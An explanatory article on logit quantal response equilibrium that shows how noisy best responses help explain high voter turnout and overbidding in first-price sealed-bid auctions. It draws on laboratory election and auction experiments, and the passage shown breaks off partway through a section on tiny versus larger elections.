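# Logit Quantal Response Equilibrium as an Explanation of Voter Turnout and of Overbidding in First-Price Auctions

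## The two puzzles and the Nash predictions behind them

Logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) is a concept in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 as a looser version of Nash equilibrium, which assumes that everyone always picks the best available option. In logit QRE, people pick better options more often than worse ones, and the gap widens as more is at stake. Economists and political scientists have used it to account for two departures from Nash equilibrium. People vote in large elections at far higher rates than Nash equilibrium predicts. In first-price sealed-bid auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid, people usually bid more than it predicts for bidders who care only about money. Researchers still disagree about how much of this behavior comes from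 noisy choice and how much from motives such as duty or a dislike of risk.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's full plan for choosing. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

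Two small elections, adapted from Palfrey and Rosenthal's *A strategic calculus of voting* (1983), show how this works. In both, each supporter gets 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. A coin toss settles ties, so a tie is worth 0.5. Voting costs 0.2.

In the first election each side has a single supporter. Voting raises a player's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 if the opponent stays home and from 0 to 0.3 if the opponent votes. Voting is therefore the best response to anything the opponent does, so the only Nash equilibrium has both players voting. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gets 0.3 in equilibrium but would get 0.5 if both stayed home.

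In the second election two people support the same side and nobody opposes them. One vote secures the win and a second adds nothing, so each would prefer that the other vote. In two of the three equilibria, exactly one person votes. In the third, each votes with probability 0.6. Voting then yields a sure 0.8, while staying home yields 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which also averages 0.8. Because the two options have the same average payoff, choosing between them at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, is a best response.

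In real elections, two sides compete, and each voter is tempted to leave the voting to others on her side. Voters also have private information, since each knows how inconvenient voting is for her but can only guess how inconvenient it is for others. In a game with private information, a strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does given what she privately knows. In equilibrium, each player's rule is a best response to the others' rules, given the probabilities of what the others might know.

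### Turnout

Anthony Downs laid the ground for the modern theory of turnout in 1957, and Gordon Tullock, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook built on it in the following decade. In the form that Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, give to this "calculus of voting", a citizen votes if

pB + D ≥ c

and abstains otherwise. The cost c covers time and trouble. B is how much better off the citizen is if the preferred side wins, and p is the probability that the citizen's own vote decides the election. D is any benefit that comes from the act of voting itself, whatever the result, such as the satisfaction of having done one's duty.

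A vote is pivotal if it makes or breaks a tie, and only a pivotal vote affects a side's chance of winning. The pivotal probability is the chance that, among everyone else's votes, the citizen's side is level or exactly one behind. If a coin toss settles ties, breaking a tie raises the side's chance of winning from one half to 1, and making a tie raises it from 0 to one half, so each is worth half of B. Leaving D aside, the expected gain from voting is therefore half the pivotal probability times B, minus the cost of voting.

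In a large election that gain is tiny. Suppose a million other people vote and each is equally likely to back either side. The chance that they split exactly evenly is about 0.0008, so a citizen who values their preferred result at $1,000 gains about 40 cents on average by voting. If each voter instead backs the same side with probability 51 per cent, the chance of an even split drops to roughly 1 in 10^90. On these numbers almost nobody should vote, yet millions do, which is known as the paradox of not voting.

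One solution is to make D large enough to cover the cost of voting, but D can then explain any turnout. In 2006, Ordeshook recalled that adding D in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, his 1968 article with Riker, raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. Palfrey and Rosenthal objected on more empirical grounds that a fixed sense of duty cannot explain why Americans turn out more for presidential elections than for off-year ones, or more for contested seats than for uncontested ones. One could reply that people feel more duty when the race is close, but that is hard to test.

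In 1974 John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed another explanation, in which voters ignore probabilities and vote to avoid the regret of having stayed home when one more vote would have mattered. But the evidence suggests that probabilities matter. Palfrey and Rosenthal point to low presidential turnout in the old one-party American South, to French legislative elections in which turnout varied with expected closeness, and to more than 2,000 Oregon school referenda in which it varied strongly with the size of the community.

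Their own answer starts with how the paradox treats p. The paradox takes high turnout as given, which makes a single vote almost worthless, so nobody should vote. But if nobody votes, the election is a tie and one vote decides it, so anyone whose cost is below half of B would do better to vote. Zero turnout is therefore not an equilibrium, and p cannot be fixed, because it depends on how many people vote, which in turn depends on p. Palfrey and Rosenthal called the paradox "a logical fallacy". Downs had noticed the circularity, and John Ledyard had built a model around it in 1981.

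Their 1983 game has two parties of known size, and everyone has the same known voting cost. Suppose that cost is below half of B. If the parties are equally large, one equilibrium has everyone voting, since each vote makes the difference between a tie and a loss. If the sizes differ, there is no equilibrium in which each person either definitely votes or definitely abstains. When one side leads by two or more votes, no single vote matters, so every voter would rather stay home. When the count is level, someone has stayed home and would gain by breaking the tie. When one side trails by a single vote, a supporter who stayed home would gain by levelling the count. If that side has no one left at home, its voters bear the cost of voting and still lose, so they would rather abstain. Some people must therefore randomise, which they will do only if voting and abstaining give the same expected payoff.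 This requires the pivotal probability (with B set to 1) to equal twice the cost.

Many combinations meet this condition. With three people on each side and a cost of 20/81, about a quarter of the value of winning, Palfrey and Rosenthal found eleven equilibria:

- One has all six people voting.
- In two, one party's members each vote with probability 2/3 and the other's with probability 1/3.
- In two more, one party votes in full while the other's members each vote with probability of about 0.70.
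- In the remaining six, exactly two members of one party vote for certain, and each member of the other party votes with probability of about 0.29.

Expected turnout ranges from just under three voters to all six, and the authors suspected that they had missed some equilibria. In large electorates, only two types of equilibrium seem to remain. Turnout approaches zero per cent in one type and twice the minority's share of the electorate in the other, even when voting costs more than a third of what winning is worth. Noldeke and Peña's *The Symmetric Equilibria of Symmetric Voter Participation Games with Complete Information* later confirmed the authors' conjectures about how many equilibria exist and how they change with the cost of voting, for the case where the parties are the same size and all voters vote with the same probability.

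So high turnout can be rational. But the same game also has equilibria with almost no turnout, and the high-turnout equilibria depend on a fine balance in which everyone knows the exact size of both parties and everyone's cost. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. When voters are unsure of other people's preferences and costs, the only people who still vote in a large electorate are those whose cost, net of any direct benefit, is negligible or negative.

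In the simplest version, party sizes are known and only voting costs are private. Each voter knows her own cost and the distribution from which all costs are drawn. All members of a party have the same pivotal probability, because it depends on what other people do and not on one's own cost. Each member therefore votes if her cost is below a cutoff equal to half that probability. The two parties' cutoffs determine how likely each member is to vote, and those likelihoods determine the pivotal probabilities. In equilibrium, these pivotal probabilities lead back to the same two cutoffs.

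Suppose two parties are of equal size and voting costs are uniformly distributed between zero and the full value of winning. With one voter on each side, every vote is pivotal and the cutoff is half the value of winning, so turnout is 50 per cent. Turnout falls to about 38 per cent with two voters on each side and about 12 per cent with fifty. In an electorate of a million it is about half of one per cent, because only people whose cost is below half of one per cent of the value of winning vote. These figures assume that everyone expects a dead heat, which is the case most favourable to voting.

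Most laboratory work has used this private-cost game because an experimenter can assign the costs and compute the equilibrium. Levine and Palfrey (2005), in *A Paradox of Voter Participation*, found less voting than the Nash prediction in their small electorates and more in their large ones.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bid wins, and the winner pays that bid. The theory below concerns private values: each bidder knows what the item is worth to him and does not know what it is worth to his rivals. (In a common-value auction, such as one for drilling rights, the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, which raises different problems.)

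A bidder who wins by bidding their full value gains nothing, because they pay exactly what the item is worth to them. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely (Kagel, 2003, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*).

The best compromise is easy to work out when values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, independently for each of n bidders, and when bidders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about expected money. Suppose every rival bids some fixed fraction of his value, say the fraction a. A rival's bid then falls anywhere between $0 and $100a with equal chance, so a bid of b beats one rival with probability b/(100a) and beats all n−1 of them with that probability multiplied by itself n−1 times. The expected profit of a bidder with value v is

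(v − b) × (b/(100a))^(n−1).

Now raise the bid by one per cent. The chance of winning goes up by about n−1 per cent. The profit from a win goes down by b/(v−b) per cent. At the best bid the two cancel, so b/(v−b) = n−1, which gives

b = (n−1)/n × v.

If everyone bids this way, everyone is playing a best response, so these bids form a Nash equilibrium. William Vickrey proved in 1961 that this equilibrium exists and is unique. Overbidding means bidding above this risk-neutral Nash bid.

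With two bidders, each bids half their value in the Nash equilibrium. Someone who values the item at $80 bids $40, wins if the rival's value is below $80, which has probability 0.8, and expects to earn $32. With four bidders, the same person bids three quarters of their value, or $60. All three rivals have lower values with probability 0.512, so the expected profit is $10.24.

If rivals bid a constant fraction a of their values, and a is at least the Nash fraction, a risk-neutral bidder should bid (n−1)/n of value regardless of a. In this setting, then, noticing that others overbid is not in itself a reason to overbid. But Rezende (2009), in *Playing like an Econometrician*, shows that a bidder who thinks rivals never bid below some positive floor should bid higher.

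In the laboratory, bids usually exceed the risk-neutral prediction of half the bidder's value. Rezende analysed 600 bids from two-person auctions that Guarino ran in 2008, and found that 82.7 per cent were above half the bidder's value and 3 per cent equalled it. On average, bids rose by about 65 cents for each extra dollar of value, compared with the predicted 50. Nobody bid above their value, but about one bidder in twenty bid exactly their value, which left no chance of profit. Guarino paid the subjects in lottery tickets, which is meant to make even risk-averse people bid as if they were risk neutral, so risk aversion does not easily explain these data.

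Overbidding is common but not universal. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Varying the number of bidders in the first-price sealed-bid auction*, call it the "most famous stylized fact" of the experimental literature but report a design in which it mostly disappears. In that design, 110 students each bid in 50 auctions and learned nothing about rivals' bids or their own earnings until the end.

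| Bidders | Risk-neutral Nash bid, share of value | Average bid, share of value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.827 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.832 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.842 |

Only the groups of three, which had just twelve people in total, clearly overbid. Underbidding in the larger groups comes mainly from bidders with low values. With fourteen bidders, people in the bottom quarter of values bid below the Nash prediction by 19% of their value, and people in the top quarter by only 4%. A bidder with a low value and thirteen rivals will almost certainly lose, so his bid hardly matters. Most experimenters announce the winning bid after each round, and when they do, bids exceed the prediction on average in groups of up to ten.

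### What the puzzles have in common

In both games a small mistake reduces the expected payoff very little. In the two-person auction, the bidder with a value of $80 expects $32 from the Nash bid of $40, $31.50 from a bid of $45 and $30 from a bid of $50, so bidding a quarter above the Nash bid lowers expected profit by about six per cent. For bids up to $50, the loss is the square of the error divided by 50. In the electorate of a million above, someone whose cost of voting is one per cent of the value of winning should stay home, but loses less than half of one per cent of that value by voting anyway.

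Such behaviour could therefore consist of errors that reduce payoffs only slightly, which the logit rule makes more common than errors that reduce them a lot. It could also reflect motives that the payoffs leave out, such as doing one's duty, helping one's side, avoiding risk, or winning for its own sake. Errors alone could explain more of the turnout puzzle than of the overbidding puzzle. In a large election, nearly everyone's best response is to stay home, so almost any mistake raises turnout. In the two-person auction, bidding $5 too little costs exactly as much as bidding $5 too much. Small errors could explain why bids scatter around the Nash line, but explaining why most of them are above it requires some further reason.

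## How logit quantal response equilibrium works

Logit QRE combines a rule for noisy choice, which economists borrowed from psychology, with a requirement that players correctly anticipate the noise in each other's choices.

### The logit rule

Psychologists used to ask people which of two lights was brighter, or which of two sounds was louder. People rarely got it wrong when one signal was much stronger, but their accuracy fell towards 50 per cent as the signals became more similar. Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 built theories of choice around findings like these. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options, so people would pick a signal three times as strong as the other 75 per cent of the time.

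Economists can apply Luce's rule by replacing brightness with expected payoff, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the rule then has two defects. It breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its predictions respond to changes that should not matter. With payoffs of $1 and $2, the rule predicts that people choose the better option two thirds of the time. Adding $10 to both payoffs lowers that share to 52 per cent, although the difference between them is still $1.

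The logit rule avoids both defects by putting each payoff through the exponential function first. If two options have expected payoffs π1 and π2, the probability of choosing option 1 is

exp(λπ1) / (exp(λπ1) + exp(λπ2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π1 − π2))).

Only the difference between the payoffs matters here, and every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it is. The precision λ measures how sharply choices respond to the difference. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1 and the choice is a coin toss. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the better option goes to 1, as in best response. In between, people are less likely to make a mistake when it would lose them more. With λ = 5, they pick the better of two options 62 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 1.

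The precision λ is measured in inverse units of payoff, so a λ of 5 for payoffs in dollars is the same as a λ of 0.05 for payoffs in cents. Multiplying all the stakes by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Some papers use a noise parameter μ = 1/λ instead.

With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option, but the relative likelihood of any two options still depends only on the difference between their payoffs. In the two-person auction, the bidder with a value of $80 gives up 50 cents of expected profit by bidding $45 instead of the Nash bid of $40, and $2 by bidding $50. At λ = 1 per dollar, he is 61 per cent as likely to bid $45 as $40, and 14 per cent as likely to bid $50 as $40. He is also 61 per cent as likely to bid $35 as $40, since that costs him the same 50 cents.

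### Beliefs that match behavior

The logit rule is enough to describe one person choosing alone. In a game, each player's payoffs depend on the other players' choices, which are also noisy, so each player has to respond to that noise.

Game theorists had put randomness into their models before quantal response equilibrium, as *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes. In 1973 John Harsanyi added small private shocks to players' payoffs, so that each player makes a definite choice that looks random to opponents who cannot see the shock. Palfrey and Rosenthal's private voting costs have the same effect. But Harsanyi studied what happens as the shocks shrink to zero, which leads back to Nash equilibrium. In 1989 Robert Rosenthal kept the noise and made choice probabilities rise linearly with expected payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey allowed for errors when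 they analysed a bargaining-like experiment in 1992, but in their model players were as likely to make an error that lost them a lot as one that lost them little.

Three years later, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, combined payoff-sensitive noise with an equilibrium condition. Each player responds noisily to the others' choice probabilities, and those probabilities must be the ones that the noisy responses produce. Such a set of probabilities is a fixed point, and McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists. As the noise vanishes, logit QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. In almost every game, the path that starts from purely random choice leads to only one Nash equilibrium, which gives theorists a way to choose among equilibria when a game has many.

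A small game from Goeree and Holt (2005), *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, illustrates the condition. Three people each decide whether to enter a place that gets crowded. Entering pays 1, unless the other two also enter, in which case it pays 0. Staying out pays a fixed amount, say 0.91. If each of the others enters with probability p, both enter with probability p², so the expected payoff from entering is 1 − p². In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, entering and staying out have the same expected payoff, so 1 − p² = 0.91 and p = 0.30.

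Now suppose that the players follow the logit rule with λ = 5. Adding noise to one player's reply to Nash opponents does not give the players' equilibrium behavior. Against opponents who enter with probability 0.30, entering and staying out have the same expected payoff, so the logit rule has the player enter half the time at any finite λ. But if all three players enter half the time, the expected payoff from entering is only 0.75, and the logit reply falls to 0.31. The reply to 0.31 is 0.49, and the reply to 0.49 is 0.32. None of these probabilities is an equilibrium, because in each case the players' behavior contradicts the beliefs they are responding to.

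In logit QRE, the p that players respond to and the p that results are the same number:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(1 − p² − 0.91))).

The equation has no neat algebraic solution because p is on both sides, but it is easy to solve in a spreadsheet, with trial values of p in one column and the logit reply to each in another.

| Probability that each other player enters | Expected gain from entering | Logit reply at λ = 5 |
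|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.350 | −0.033 | 0.459 |
| 0.400 | −0.070 | 0.413 |
| 0.407 | −0.076 | 0.407 |
| 0.450 | −0.113 | 0.363 |
| 0.500 | −0.160 | 0.310 |

The two columns of probabilities match at about 0.41. Players enter more often than in the Nash equilibrium, and an entrant earns about 0.83 on average, less than the 0.91 from staying out. The equilibrium entry rate is 0.47 at λ = 1, 0.35 at λ = 20 and 0.31 at λ = 100.

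Repeatedly computing the logit response to the previous response also reaches 0.41 in this example, though slowly. At λ = 6 this method fails because the swings get wider with each round. For serious work, Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, recommend starting from random choice, where the answer is obvious, and following the curve of equilibria as the precision changes.

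### Noise as error and noise as private payoff

The logit rule also follows from a model in which nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that each option carries a payoff shock, a random term that only the player sees. The player chooses option 1 if

π1 + ε1/λ > π2 + ε2/λ,

where ε1 and ε2 are independent draws from the same distribution. Rearranging, the player chooses option 1 if ε2 − ε1 is less than λ(π1 − π2). The choice probability is therefore the chance that the difference between two random draws falls below λ times the payoff difference. Normally distributed shocks give what statisticians call the probit rule. Shocks from the extreme-value distribution, in which a draw is below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), give the logit rule.

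The proof is short. Write x for λ(π1 − π2). If ε1 happens to equal t, option 1 wins when ε2 is below t + x, which has probability exp(−e^(−t)e^(−x)). To average over all possible t, multiply by the density of the distribution, e^(−t)exp(−e^(−t)), and integrate. Substituting s = e^(−t) turns the integral into

∫ exp(−s(1 + e^(−x))) ds, for s from 0 to infinity,

which equals 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logit rule. At λ = 5 the shocks are large. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.36, in a game where the whole prize is 1.

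The noise may consist of errors, such as the distractions, perception biases and miscalculations that Goeree and Holt mention. Or it may consist of real differences in what people want, such as altruism, envy or a sense of duty that varies between people and from day to day. Under the second interpretation, everyone chooses without error, and their behavior looks random only to someone who cannot see their shocks. McKelvey and Palfrey's follow-up paper, *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996), showed formally that QRE is equivalent to equilibrium in a game with privately perturbed payoffs.

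Both readings lead to the same formula, so an observer cannot tell them apart from choice frequencies alone. If someone votes when the cost is greater than the expected benefit, on one reading they made a small mistake, and on the other they got something out of voting that the observer did not include in the payoffs.

Under the second reading, noisy choice resembles the motives that others offer as rival explanations. A payoff shock in favor of voting is hard to distinguish from a sense of duty. The theories differ because the model assumes that the shocks to all options come from the same distribution, so on average they favor neither voting nor abstaining, whereas a sense of duty favors voting. This assumption also restricts the behavior the model can explain. If the shocks could be chosen freely, the model could fit any behavior, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the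 Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

### The diagram and the pull towards one half

Goeree and Holt solve games with two options by drawing two lines on a graph. The horizontal axis is p, the probability that each player takes part. The vertical axis is the expected payoff from taking part minus the expected payoff from staying out.

The payoff-difference line depends only on the game. In the congestion game its height is 1 − p² − 0.91. It starts at 0.09 when nobody else enters, crosses zero at the Nash probability of 0.30 and falls to −0.91 when everybody else does.

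The inverse-distribution curve depends only on the noise. Its height at p is the payoff difference at which a noisy player takes part with probability p. For the logit rule, this is ln(p/(1 − p))/λ. The curve rises from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, and it crosses zero at p = 1/2 because a player is equally likely to pick either of two options with equal payoffs.

You can find the noisy reply to any p by moving vertically from that p on the horizontal axis to the payoff-difference line, then horizontally to the curve. At p = 0.30, the line is at zero, and moving right from there reaches the curve at 0.50. At p = 0.50, the line is at −0.16, and moving left reaches the curve at 0.31. Logit QRE is the point where the line and the curve cross, because the noisy reply to that p is p itself. In this game they cross at p = 0.41, at a height of about −0.08.

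The crossing must lie between the Nash probability and one half. Here, the Nash probability is below one half and the payoff difference falls as more people take part. At the Nash probability, the line is at zero and the curve is below zero. At one half, the curve is at zero and the line is below zero. They must therefore cross between these two points, and they cross only once because the line always falls and the curve always rises. The same argument works in reverse when the Nash probability is above one half. For example, if staying out of the congestion game pays 0.36 instead of 0.91, the Nash probability is 0.80 and logit QRE with λ = 5 gives 0.69.

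None of this depends on the logit rule, because any independent and identically distributed shocks give a curve that rises through zero at one half. More noise makes the curve steeper around its midpoint and moves the crossing towards one half, while less noise flattens it and moves the crossing towards the Nash probability. If the Nash probability lay between one half and the rate at which people took part, no amount of noise could explain that rate.

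The evidence from entry experiments mostly fits logit quantal response equilibrium. In an experiment by Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), which Goeree and Holt reanalyse, groups of 20 people chose between a sure payoff and a market that paid less as more people entered. The experimenters varied the market's capacity so that the Nash probability of entry ranged from 0 to about 0.95. People generally entered too often when this probability was below one half and too rarely when it was above. In another experiment, six people split themselves between two markets. The Nash probability of choosing each market was exactly one half, so noise should not change it. The average number in each market did not differ significantly from three in any of the 11 baseline sessions, although people switched markets less often than independent coin tosses would imply.

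A study by Camerer and Lovallo (1999) shows a limit of the theory. Subjects decided whether to enter a contest for a fixed number of prizes, and the Nash probability of entry was at least one half. When a random draw ranked the entrants, too few people entered in all eight sessions, as the diagram implies. When subjects knew that their rank would depend on how well they answered trivia questions, too many entered. Noise cannot cause excess entry when the Nash probability is above one half. Camerer and Lovallo attribute it to overconfidence and to people forgetting that their rivals had also chosen to take part, which Goeree and Holt find plausible.

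The diagram also shows what happens in very large groups. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone gets a benefit if at least one person pays a cost, so each player has less reason to volunteer as the group grows. With a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, the Nash equilibrium probability that a given player volunteers falls from 0.75 with two players to 0.12 with twelve. It falls so fast that the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 6 per cent to 22 per cent. In logit QRE, a volunteer can lose at most 0.2 however large the group, so each player volunteers with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(0.2λ)). At the precision estimated from the experiment, this floor is about 0.1, so in a large enough group somebody almost certainly volunteers. Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 paper that, in the laboratory, failures to get a volunteer became steadily rarer as groups grew from three to twelve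 people. The floor is relevant to turnout because voting in a large election also has a small cost and almost no chance of changing the result.

The pull towards one half occurs only if taking part becomes less attractive as more people do it. In a game where people want to do what others do, such as a joint project that fails unless everyone contributes, the payoff-difference line slopes upwards and can cross the curve several times. Noise may then push players towards everyone taking part or nobody taking part.

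### Estimating precision from data

Researchers cannot observe λ directly, so they estimate it from choices, usually by maximum likelihood, as McKelvey and Palfrey did in 1995. For each value of λ, the model gives a probability for every choice a player could make. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the choices people actually made, which is how probable the data would be if that λ were the true one. The estimate is the λ with the highest likelihood.

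Suppose that in the congestion game people enter 38 times out of 100. At λ = 5 the model predicts entry with probability 0.407, so the likelihood is 0.407^38 × 0.593^62. The likelihood is highest at about λ = 9, where the predicted entry rate is exactly 0.38. The data are about 18 times as probable at λ = 9 as under random play and about four times as probable as under the Nash probability of 0.30, but only 1.2 times as probable as at λ = 5. A hundred choices are therefore quite strong evidence against random play but weak evidence for a λ of 9 over a λ of 5. If people had entered only 20 times, the estimate would have been infinite, because no logit QRE of this game has an entry rate below 0.30.

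Nash equilibrium on its own is awkward to test using likelihood. If it rules out a choice, observing that choice even once makes the likelihood zero, however well the equilibrium fits the rest of the data. Logit QRE gives every choice some probability, so researchers can fit it to any set of choices and compare its fit with that of other models.

McKelvey and Palfrey applied the method to an experiment by Jack Ochs in which the row player chose Up or Down and the column player chose Left or Right. The row player won 4 if the choices were Up and Left and 1 if they were Down and Right. Otherwise the column player won 1. In the Nash equilibrium the row player chooses Up half the time, which keeps the column player indifferent between Left and Right, and the column player chooses Left a fifth of the time. Bland and Turocy repeated the estimation and matched the original results.

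| Periods | Up, actual and fitted | Left, actual and fitted | λ | λ by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.615 | 0.366, 0.383 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.610 | 0.393, 0.405 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.614 | 0.302, 0.301 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.500 | 0.285, 0.200 | infinite | 0 |

In every logit QRE of this game, the row player chooses Up at least half the time. The payoff of 4 attracts noisy players to Up, and the column player does not avoid Left often enough to offset this. Ochs's row players favoured Up through most of the experiment. The model fits almost exactly in periods 33 to 48, but less well at the start, when row players chose Up less often than the model implies.

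The last column uses a shortcut that Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed in 2005. If players' beliefs are correct, the frequencies in the data are good estimates of those beliefs. A researcher can therefore use them to calculate each option's average payoff, treat those payoffs as fixed, and fit the logit rule without solving for the equilibrium. The two methods agree closely in the middle of the experiment but give opposite answers at the end. In the last four periods both players chose the better-paying option less than half the time, so the shortcut yields a λ of zero, which is random choice. The full method yields Nash equilibrium, because that is the point on the curve of equilibria closest to the data. Bland and Turocy attribute the difference to the shortcut treating the game as a set of separate decisions, and they warn that it can be most misleading in games where players randomise in equilibrium.

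## Laboratory elections

In the laboratory, researchers can compare actual turnout with the Nash prediction, which is very hard in a real election. Most experimenters also remove political content by having participants choose between neutral options such as X and Y, which leaves little room for a sense of civic duty.

### Two sides of six and a known cost

Schram and Sonnemans (1996), in *Voter turnout as a participation game*, tested Palfrey and Rosenthal's 1983 model, in which everyone knows what voting costs everyone else. Their main winner-take-all design had two sides of six people. Each member of the winning side earned 2.5 units, voting cost 1 unit, and a coin toss settled ties. Other groups played a version that mimics proportional representation, in which each person earned 2.22 units times their side's share of the votes and voting cost 0.7. Each group played 20 elections and learned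 the results as they went.

A pivotal vote in the winner-take-all version is worth half of 2.5, or 1.25, so people are indifferent between voting and abstaining when their vote is pivotal with probability 0.8. This version has two equilibria in which everyone votes with the same probability, about 5 per cent in one and about 95 per cent in the other. The proportional version has only one, at about 9 per cent.

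Turnout was not near either extreme. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, reports that it started at around 50 per cent in the winner-take-all elections and fell steadily to about 25 per cent by the last one. In the proportional elections it fell from about 30 to about 20 per cent. Schram and Sonnemans also tried electorates of 14 and 28, but neither electorate size nor party size made much difference. Palfrey thinks turnout might have continued to fall towards the low-turnout equilibrium if the sessions had been longer, but calls this highly conjectural.

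Goeree and Holt reanalysed these elections with logit QRE. They chose λ = 1.25 to match the early rounds of the winner-take-all version, and this gives a turnout of about 37 per cent. Doubling λ to 2.5 lowers turnout to about 28 per cent, close to where it ended up in the elections.

The model gives much higher turnout than the low Nash equilibrium because people lose little by voting when abstaining would be better. If everyone else votes half the time, a vote is pivotal with probability 0.45, so it yields 0.56 on average and costs 1. The expected loss of 0.44 is about the largest possible in this game. With λ = 2.5, someone facing that loss still votes a quarter of the time, so turnout cannot fall below about 25 per cent.

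Noise also removes the high-turnout equilibrium. With λ = 2.5, a person votes 95 per cent of the time only if voting is worth about 1.2 units more than abstaining. But even a person whose vote is certain to be pivotal gains only 0.25 units after the cost of voting.

The evidence for logit QRE here is weaker than the close match suggests. Goeree and Holt picked the two values of λ to suit the data, so the model can accommodate the fall in turnout but did not predict it. They point out, however, that λ = 2.5 alone could produce a decline if turnout began high and people gradually adjusted to one another.

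The model does worse on the difference between the two voting rules. It predicts turnout of about 37 per cent under both rules at λ = 1.25 and a gap of about one point at λ = 2.5. This fits the final rounds, when turnout was similar, but not the first rounds, when the gap was about 20 points on Palfrey's figures. Palfrey suggests that people were unsure which equilibrium the others were playing, since only the winner-take-all game has equilibria with turnout above one half.

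### Private costs and electorates of 3 to 51

In *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, Levine and Palfrey (2007) gave each voter a private cost of voting so that each election had exactly one Nash equilibrium, because tests are hard to interpret when a game has several. The electorates had 3, 9, 27 or 51 voters. The larger party had one more member than the smaller in a toss-up and twice as many in a landslide, so the two designs were the same with three voters.

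Levine and Palfrey ran 850 elections with three voters and 1,500 larger ones. They randomly assigned people to parties before each election. Each person also drew a private cost of voting, with every value between 0 and 55 points equally likely. The cost took the form of a bonus for abstaining, and the instructions did not mention voting, winning or losing. Members of the winning party each earned 105 points and members of the losing party 5. In a tie, everyone earned 55.

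A pivotal vote is worth 50 points in this game, so a voter's Nash cutoff is 50 times the probability that her vote is pivotal. In the Nash equilibrium of the 51-voter toss-up, that probability is about 26 per cent for a member of the smaller party, so her cutoff is 13 points. About 24 per cent of the costs she might draw are below it.

The table below compares observed turnout with the Nash equilibrium and with logit QRE at λ = 7, the single value that Levine and Palfrey estimated from all their data. This λ is for payoffs measured in units of 100 points, the difference between winning and losing. Observed turnout for the three larger electorates comes from Merlo and Palfrey, and the descriptions for the smallest come from Kuo and Wang's *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game* (2013).

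| Voters | Election | Party | Observed turnout, % | Nash, % | Logit QRE, λ = 7, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 against 2 | smaller | slightly above Nash | 54 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 against 2 | larger | far below Nash | 64 | 62 |
| 9 | landslide | smaller | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| 9 | landslide | larger | 40 | 37 | 39 |
| 9 | toss-up | smaller | 48 | 46 | 47 |
| 9 | toss-up | larger | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| 27 | landslide | smaller | 38 | 27 | 30 |
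| 27 | landslide | larger | 28 | 23 | 27 |
| 27 | toss-up | smaller | 39 | 30 | 35 |
| 27 | toss-up | larger | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| 51 | landslide | smaller | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| 51 | landslide | larger | 27 | 17 | 23 |
| 51 | toss-up | smaller | 39 | 24 | 30 |
| 51 | toss-up | larger | 36 | 24 | 30 |

The three effects that theorists expected mostly appeared:

- **Size:** turnout fell as the electorate grew, except that in toss-ups it was no lower with 51 voters than with 27.
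- **Competition:** both parties turned out more in toss-ups than in landslides, at every size.
- **Underdog:** the smaller party turned out at a higher rate in every election with nine or more voters. With three voters, Nash equilibrium itself implies the opposite.

Election results were even closer to the Nash equilibrium than turnout was. For each treatment, Palfrey reports how often the smaller party won and how often the result was close enough for one vote to matter. The observed and predicted rates lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.03. This can happen even when turnout is far above equilibrium, because the probability of being pivotal falls slowly as turnout rises. In the 51-voter toss-up, raising turnout from 24 per cent to between 36 and 39 per cent lowers a minority voter's chance of being pivotal only from about 26 to about 23 per cent.

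### Why noise lowers turnout in tiny elections and raises it in larger ones

With λ = 7, a voter whose cost is 10 points above her cutoff votes 33 per cent of the time, and one whose cost is 30 points above it votes 11 per cent of the time. Voters whose costs are 10 and 30 points below the cutoff abstain at the same rates. Levine and Palfrey plotted turnout against cost for all their treatments together and found that the logit curve with λ = 7 fitted the data closely.

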